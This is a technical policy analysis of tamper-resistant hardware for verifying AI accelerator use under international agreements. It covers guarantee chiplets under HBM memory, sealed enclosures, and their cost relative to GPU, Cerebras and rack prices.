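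Versal TR might be more useful as the guarantee processor itself. The largest chip offers about 18 times the computing power that Petrie and Aarne's sampling checks on an H100 would need. It would also be harder to plant a useful backdoor in it, as with any FPGA. But the standard chip's Ethernet circuits run at 100 gigabits a second, so the chip would be better suited to checking samples than to serving as an interlock on an 800-gigabit link. Other parts of the chip are closed, and a state that distrusts American companies would have little reason to accept it.

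### A guarantee processor under the memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory beside the compute die in most data-centre accelerators. It consists of memory layers stacked on a base die (Electronic Design, *HBM4 and SPHBM4*). Petrie proposes putting an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small separate die, beneath each stack to observe traffic between the memory and the accelerator.

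The chiplet could sign several kinds of claim. It could take a snapshot of the memory, which would contain the model's weights, or record the instructions that the GPU loads. It could also recompute random samples of the work and check some of the data transfers.

Suppose the owner declares that the accelerator multiplied two square tables of numbers, each with 8,192 rows and columns. The full calculation takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but recomputing one number in the result takes only 16,384. Checking 500 randomly chosen numbers takes about eight million operations, less than 0.001% of the full calculation, and would almost certainly expose an owner who had falsified 1% of the results.

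The owner must declare which numbers are where in memory, but the chiplet doesn't have to trust the declaration, because a false one would fail the checks. Petrie says the method doesn't rely on the integrity of the main accelerator die either. This is an advantage over a processor on the board, which reads memory through components that the owner may control. Nvidia's confidential computing blocks such reads but leaves the data in GPU memory unencrypted, so a chiplet under the memory could still read it. If Nvidia encrypted this memory too, the chiplet would need the keys.

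A single chiplet would observe only part of the work. An H100 has five active memory stacks, each handling about 600 gigabytes a second. The numbers in one calculation may be spread over all five, so the chiplets would need a protected way to exchange data. GPUs also often combine several steps and write only the final result to memory. The chiplets would then have to recompute the whole sequence.

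Some data never leaves the compute die, but this gap is small on a GPU. The H100's 50-megabyte cache could hold about 25 million parameters at two bytes each, far fewer than a modern language model has.

### Accelerators without the right memory

Petrie and Aarne point out that all leading accelerators depend on HBM and that it is difficult to manufacture. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it, so one chiplet design could reach many brands of accelerator. The standard connection between memory and accelerator makes this easier, but not every design uses it:

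| Hardware | Main working memory | Would the chiplet fit? |
|---|---|---|
| New accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Google | HBM | Yes, if the makers agree |
| Accelerators with custom HBM | HBM with a non-standard connection | Only with a new design |
| Cerebras wafer | Memory on the wafer | No |
| Graphcore GC200 | Memory on the die | No |
| d-Matrix's planned accelerators | The company's own stacked memory | Not without a new design |
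| AMD Versal Premium Gen 2 with memory in the package | LPDDR5X, a type common in phones and laptops | No |
| Nvidia Tesla M40 | Memory chips on the card | No |

Custom memory may become more common. Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture* promises 25% more area for computing and a memory connection that uses 70% less power if designers abandon the standard connection. Tom's Hardware's *New 3D stacked memory tech seeks to dethrone HBM in AI inference* reports d-Matrix's own forecast that its next generation will be ten times as fast as HBM when running trained models.

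The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) standard also changes, and a guarantee chiplet would have to change with it. AMD (2026) promises at least 15 years of support for its Versal chips with other memory in the package, and contrasts this with HBM's shorter product cycles. Huawei has also announced HBM of its own design, so an agreement that covered its newest chips would need Huawei's cooperation as well as that of the three main suppliers.

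Petrie expects the chiplet's position to give it "inherent physical tamper-resistance". It is harder to reach than a chip on a board, but attackers can still reach the connections inside a package. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) demonstrates a laser attack on the wires between chiplets. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* describes a simpler weakness in FPGAs made of several dies. The design treated the links between dies as internal, so anyone who took the package apart could read the unencrypted configuration through them. A guarantee chiplet would therefore have to encrypt its messages even over a few millimetres.

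### Package or board

| | Sensor die on the back | Guarantee chiplet under the memory | Enclosure and guarantee processor on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Has to match the compute die and let its heat through | Only accelerators with HBM | Most boards, after changes for size, cooling and cables |
| Throughput | No workload data passes through it | Has to keep up with the memory, at least for samples | Has to keep up with the links that leave the board |
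| Visibility | None | Memory contents and traffic | Traffic that leaves the board, and memory if the accelerator permits reads |
| Binding | The die won't start without its sensors, but the package works on any board | The chiplet moves with the package | None against an overt owner, unless the enclosure destroys the die |
| Existing hardware | No | No | Yes |
| Whose cooperation it needs | The accelerator's maker | The accelerator's maker and the memory's maker | The owner, and the maker for some checks |

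The memory chiplet is the most attractive of the three for new accelerators, because it can monitor the work in detail and is hard to separate from the accelerator. An owner willing to defy the rules openly could still ignore its signatures. Petrie proposes claims rather than enforcement, but if memory traffic passed through the chiplet, it could also stop the accelerator by withholding data. To get around this, the owner would have to replace every memory stack, which requires packaging-factory equipment.

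Enclosures are likely to arrive sooner than protection inside the package. The Xilinx application claims priority from September 2023. If it describes Versal TR, more than four years will have passed between invention and production, at a company that designs both dies. That is slightly longer than the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for building flexHEG hardware into accelerators. The memory chiplet has no announced product or schedule. If states reached an agreement in 2027, they would have to start with enclosures around existing boards.

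### What each layer leaves open

AMD says its sensor die reduces the need for separate enclosures, which may be true for a customer protecting secrets inside one chip. But AI hardware also has to protect the wires between chips, and a shield on the back of the die doesn't cover those. In Battering RAM, a 2025 attack on server memory, researchers inserted a device that cost less than $50, according to TechRadar. An enclosure around the server would have made the device harder to insert.

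AMD also treats these wires as a separate problem. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company listed secure connections and memory as a requirement alongside secure start-up.

The enclosure in turn benefits from a protected package. An attacker has to remove the cooler before reaching the back of the die, and an alarm at that moment gives the chip time to erase its keys. If the alarm fails, the attacker still has to defeat the sensor die, probably with different equipment.

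In the illustrative example of freeing 80,000 accelerators from enclosures that disable the die, defeating one layer of protection cost about $21,500 per freed accelerator. Suppose that a second layer costs another $100 million to study and $5,000 per attempt, that it also disables the die after a failed attempt, and that four attempts in five again succeed. Only 64% of accelerators would survive both attacks, and the cost would rise to about $48,000 per freed accelerator, close to the $56,000 price of a new one. For a state with no use for accelerators that it fails to free, the cost would rise from $7,500 to about $16,600, which might still be worth paying.

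These figures depend on the assumption that breaking one layer doesn't help an attacker break the other. A leaked signing key or a flaw in the start-up software could defeat both at once. A second layer also adds false alarms, since a faulty sensor die would stop a working accelerator from starting.

Sealed boards could come first, covering hardware already in use, and later accelerators could also have protection inside the package. Once the package protected the keys and could disable the die, the enclosure might only need to show signs of entry, which would make it cheaper and easier to repair.

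## What enclosures add to the price of cheap and expensive accelerators

The cost of sealing a chip depends more on its size and cooling than on its price, so sealing adds a much larger percentage to the price of cheap hardware. A $300 enclosure would add 15% to the price of a $2,000 graphics card but only 1% to that of a $30,000 accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that increases of 1–2% would be tolerated normally, 5% under regulation and 20% with strong political support. By those figures, the accelerator's owner might accept the enclosure under normal conditions, but the graphics card's owner would accept it only with strong political support.

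### A cost model

A fuller estimate has to include engineering, repairs and inspections:

added share = (E + P + D/N + S) / V

| Term | What it covers | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| E | Parts and assembly of the enclosure | A parts estimate for a shell around a pod |
| P | The guarantee processor | The planned cost of one prototype |
| D/N | Engineering cost, divided by the number of units | A budget range and staffing estimates |
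| S | Servicing and inspection over the hardware's life | None for sealed AI hardware |
| V | The price of the hardware inside | Shop prices, purchase orders and analysts' estimates |

There is good evidence only for V. The price of a bank's security module would be a poor guide to E, because it also covers the processor, the software and the certification, and these costs are spread over a small number of sales.

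In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described a prototype, then under construction from off-the-shelf parts, that would cost less than $5,000 per unit. The AI processor accounted for most of that, which leaves less than $2,500 for everything else. But the prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and colleagues saw no major reason to expect a high cost per enclosure in production, though they said the cost would depend on the design.

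The computing power a guarantee processor needs also gives a rough idea of P. Sampling checks on a Blackwell chip need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If the guarantee processor's computing power cost as much per unit as the accelerator's, P would be about $290 for a $55,000 accelerator. Encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take another 3%, or $1,650 at the same rate, although dedicated encryption hardware should cost much less.

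### What the pod estimate includes

MIRI gives the most detailed parts estimate, $35,000 to $150,000 for its sheet-metal shell around eight racks. That is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value at $4 million per rack, or about $60 to $260 for each of the 576 accelerators.

The metal is a tiny part of the enclosure's cost. A shell needs about 68 square metres of steel sheet, which costs $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly. MIRI expects the power filters to cost the most, perhaps along with the radio equipment. Manufacturers now make most such filters to order and by hand, so MIRI had to guess what they would cost in mass production. For the low end of its range, it doubled the total price of the main components to allow for assembly and testing.

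The estimate assumes production for AI clusters worldwide, so a single trial site would probably pay more. It also leaves out guards, destructive inspections and the devices that record traffic. In a pod that trains models, converting the optical links could cost several times as much as the shell. The shell has no tamper response, so $60 to $260 is probably too low for an enclosure that has to detect drilling and erase keys.

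### What the hardware costs in 2026

Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous generation, the GB300 NVL72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The bank expects large buyers to pay $55,000 for each Rubin GPU. Bernstein, which expects memory prices to keep rising, puts the Vera Rubin rack higher, at $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

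For the GB300, Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* quotes a source who put the price at $6 million to $6.5 million. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an article on an investment firm's website, gives just under $5 million. The lower figure seems the most reliable because it comes from recent purchase orders, although the orders were small and Data Gravity altered the numbers slightly to hide the buyer's identity.

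Even the widest of these gaps changes the share that an enclosure adds to an accelerator's price by less than a factor of two. The uncertainty about what an enclosure would cost is much larger.

Consumer graphics cards have become expensive too. The Nvidia RTX 5080 launched at $999, but in late 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* found none in stock for delivery from a reputable seller for less than about $2,000. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics-card prices rose 35% in three months.

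A Cerebras system is harder to price. Its wafer has about as much silicon as 29 B200s. Data Gravity's breakdown implies about $47,000 for each GPU module in a GB300 rack, and 29 of those would cost about $1.4 million. The figure used below is $1.5 million, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two because silicon area is a crude basis for a price.

### Four products compared

The table applies the model to each product over five years. The inputs are guesses, except for the prices of the card, GPU and rack. Each product has its own enclosure, and adapting the design to that product costs $5 million. The unit counts are one million cards, 100,000 GPUs, 800 wafers and 1,389 racks.

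| | RTX 5080 card | Rubin GPU | Cerebras system, one wafer | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (V) | $2,000 | $55,000 | $1,500,000 | $7,800,000 |
| Enclosure (E) | $200 | $600 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Guarantee processor (P) | $100 | $300 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Engineering per unit (D/N) | $5 | $50 | $6,250 | $3,600 |
| Servicing and inspection (S) | $100 | $250 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
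| Total | $405 | $1,200 | $36,250 | $93,600 |
| Added share | 20% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Added share if E and P are three times as high | 50% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 2.7% |

For the card and the GPU, S covers a $20 seal check each year. It also includes one supervised repair, at $1,500, for every ten GPUs. S includes two supervised repairs for the wafer, at $5,000, and two for the rack, at $15,000.

The added cost is within the normal tolerance of 1–2% for the rack and slightly above it for the GPU and the wafer. If the enclosure and processor cost three times as much, the added cost for all three would still be about what Petrie and Aarne think a regulation could justify. For the card, the added cost is already at the limit for strong political support, and tripling it would put it far beyond that.

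The comparison slightly overstates the percentage added for the GPU, which can't work without its CPUs, memory and switches. For a cluster owner, the increase relative to the price of the whole rack is more relevant. Each GPU's share of a $7.8 million rack is about $108,000, and $1,200 is only 1.1% of that.

The $50,000 enclosure would cost slightly less than the cooling equipment in a Vera Rubin rack, for which Data Gravity cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $56,000. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, gives $116,730 for the rack's circuit boards. An enclosure that cost twice as much as all those boards would add only 3% to the rack's price.

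Memory now costs about $2 million per rack, roughly $1.6 million more than in the previous generation. That increase is 17 times the rack's total in the table. Buyers are evidently not very sensitive to a 1% change in price, although spending on memory gets them a faster machine and spending on an enclosure does not.

The tolerances also assume that the buyer could get the same hardware without an enclosure. If a government licensed only sealed racks for export, a buyer might accept far more than 20%, as the prices reportedly paid for smuggled racks in China suggest.

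### Unusual accelerators sold in small numbers

Some of the engineering is the same for every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for designing an open-source guarantee processor and about 20 for a common way to describe and check workloads. Other work must be at least partly redone for each new accelerator. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years for adapting tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators, and about 4 for software that translates an accelerator's programs into the common description.

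If each accelerator needed all of that adaptation, the work would take 6 to 14 person-years, or about $2 million to $5 million at an assumed $350,000 per person-year. A tamper-responsive enclosure could take much longer to adapt. Designing a guarantee chip for a single product and setting up its production would add further costs, so a small manufacturer would do better to use a standard processor or an FPGA.

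The engineering share is D/N divided by V, which is the same as D divided by the total sales of the product. A small number of units is therefore affordable if each one is expensive:

| Total sales of the product | Added share with $5 million of engineering | Added share with $50 million of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 500% |
| $100 million | 5% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
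| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |

At $1.5 million each, 800 Cerebras wafers are worth $1.2 billion. Adapting an existing enclosure design, at a cost of about $5 million, would add about 0.4% to their price. If Cerebras had to pay for a $50 million programme by itself, that would add about 4%. A start-up that sold 1,000 photonic cards at $10,000 each would have sales of only $10 million, so even the $5 million adaptation would add 50%.

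A rule that made every manufacturer pay for its own enclosure would therefore favour Nvidia over small competitors. Governments could avoid this by paying for the common parts and some of the adaptation. They could also exempt product lines that sell fewer than a set number of units, since 1,000 cards of an unusual type are unlikely to matter much to an agreement. But the exemption would also need a limit on computing power, or a few very powerful machines could qualify.

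### The costs of keeping hardware sealed

Running costs could easily exceed the price of the enclosure. Data Gravity calculates that five years of electricity for a GB300 rack costs about $1.1 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation and space in a rented facility cost about $1.45 million a year, so each idle day wastes about $4,000. The next table combines these figures with guesses about a sealed rack that cost $5 million:

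| Cost over five years | Assumption | Share of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity | 3% more power | 0.7% |
| A false alarm that stops the rack | One stop of four days | 0.3% |
| False alarms that destroy racks | 0.2% of racks a year | 0.5% on average |
| Failed GPUs that nobody replaces | 2% fail each year | about 5% |
| Lower resale value | A quarter less for a rack worth 20% of its original price | 5% |

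Only one of the two kinds of false alarm applies to a given enclosure, because a false alarm stops the rack if the enclosure erases keys and destroys it if the enclosure disables the chips. The 0.5% for destruction accounts for the value an older rack has already lost. It is only an average, and an owner with a single rack could lose millions of dollars at once. Insurance could spread that risk, but an insurer would probably want evidence about false alarms that nobody has yet.

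Leaving failed GPUs in place wastes about $250,000 of a $5 million rack, five times the $50,000 assumed for the enclosure. An owner would save money by paying twice as much for an enclosure that technicians can open under supervision, as long as the inspectors' visits cost less than the lost capacity.

The effect on resale value is the most speculative item. A second-hand buyer might pay less for a rack that needs inspections and operating licences. Removing the enclosure before the sale would restore the price, but it would also release 72 unrestricted GPUs. The discount should shrink if most buyers need sealed hardware anyway, and sealed racks might sell for more in countries that require them.

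Guards add a cost per site. If guarding a data centre around the clock takes 20 people at $150,000 a year each, it costs $15 million over five years. That is about 0.3% of the value of a site with 100,000 accelerators at $56,000 each, but 27% for a site with 1,000. Taking apart a sample of ten racks would destroy another 0.7% of the large site's value each time, which is more than the top of MIRI's range for the shell's parts.

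### Whether to seal ordinary graphics cards

Enclosures add a high percentage to the price of cheap cards, and the simplest solution is to exempt those cards. Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting small clusters from most rules because the main concern is large-scale AI. Training the largest models requires many accelerators with fast links, which consumer cards lack.

Memory adds to the difficulty. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 16 terabytes of memory. That fits in a single Vera Rubin rack but would take 500 RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top consumer card, with 32 gigabytes each. The cards would have to exchange updates constantly over connections much slower than the rack's. A developer might still manage it, but the cluster would be inefficient and hard to hide.

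Petrie and colleagues also suggest judging the exemption by the computing power that already exists outside the rules. If anyone can build a cluster of a certain size from unsealed hardware, such as the cards already in homes and offices, restricting new hardware below that size achieves little. But the exempt clusters in their proposal consist of sealed chips whose guarantee processors limit connections outside the cluster. Owners of unsealed cards would face no such limit on joining them together. Better training methods may also reduce the amount of hardware that a dangerous model needs.

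The case for exempting cards is also much weaker for running finished models than for training them. Three RTX 5090s can hold a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, so an owner with 3,000 cards could run about 1,000 copies. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, so they could be in different buildings. If an agreement restricted who could run a certain model, a large stock of unsealed cards would leave a serious gap in it.

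Some companies may already use the cards this way. *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (TechRadar, 2026) describes reports that builders of AI servers were buying them by the pallet. The evidence is weak, because one of the photographs appears to be AI-generated and the original report didn't say how many cards the companies had bought. Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited data-centre use of these cards since 2017, but a licence can't physically prevent it.

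The shortage has also raised card prices. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* shows how far the price had risen by about the start of September 2026, and by mid-September the cheapest one in the United States cost $6,389. Later that autumn, sellers were asking up to $12,000. The $405 of protection from the earlier table would add 20% at the launch price, 6% at the mid-September price and 3% at $12,000. If demand from AI companies raises a card's price, protection therefore adds a smaller percentage to it. The percentage would rise again once the shortage ended, and it is still high for the cheapest cards. An RTX 5050 cost $299 in September, so $300 of protection would about double its price.

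Inspecting cards in people's homes would be a bigger obstacle than the price. Millions of owners use them for games and have no reason to admit an inspector. A more practical rule would require one enclosure around each server that contains several cards. If protecting a server with eight RTX 5090s cost $2,000, it would add about 4% to the price of the cards at $6,389 each, or 12.5% at the launch price.

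An owner could evade that rule by spreading the cards among ordinary computers, so regulators would also need records of bulk purchases. Sealing individual cards doesn't look worthwhile for enforcing a limit on large training runs, but sealing whole servers of them could be if the agreement also restricts who may run a model.
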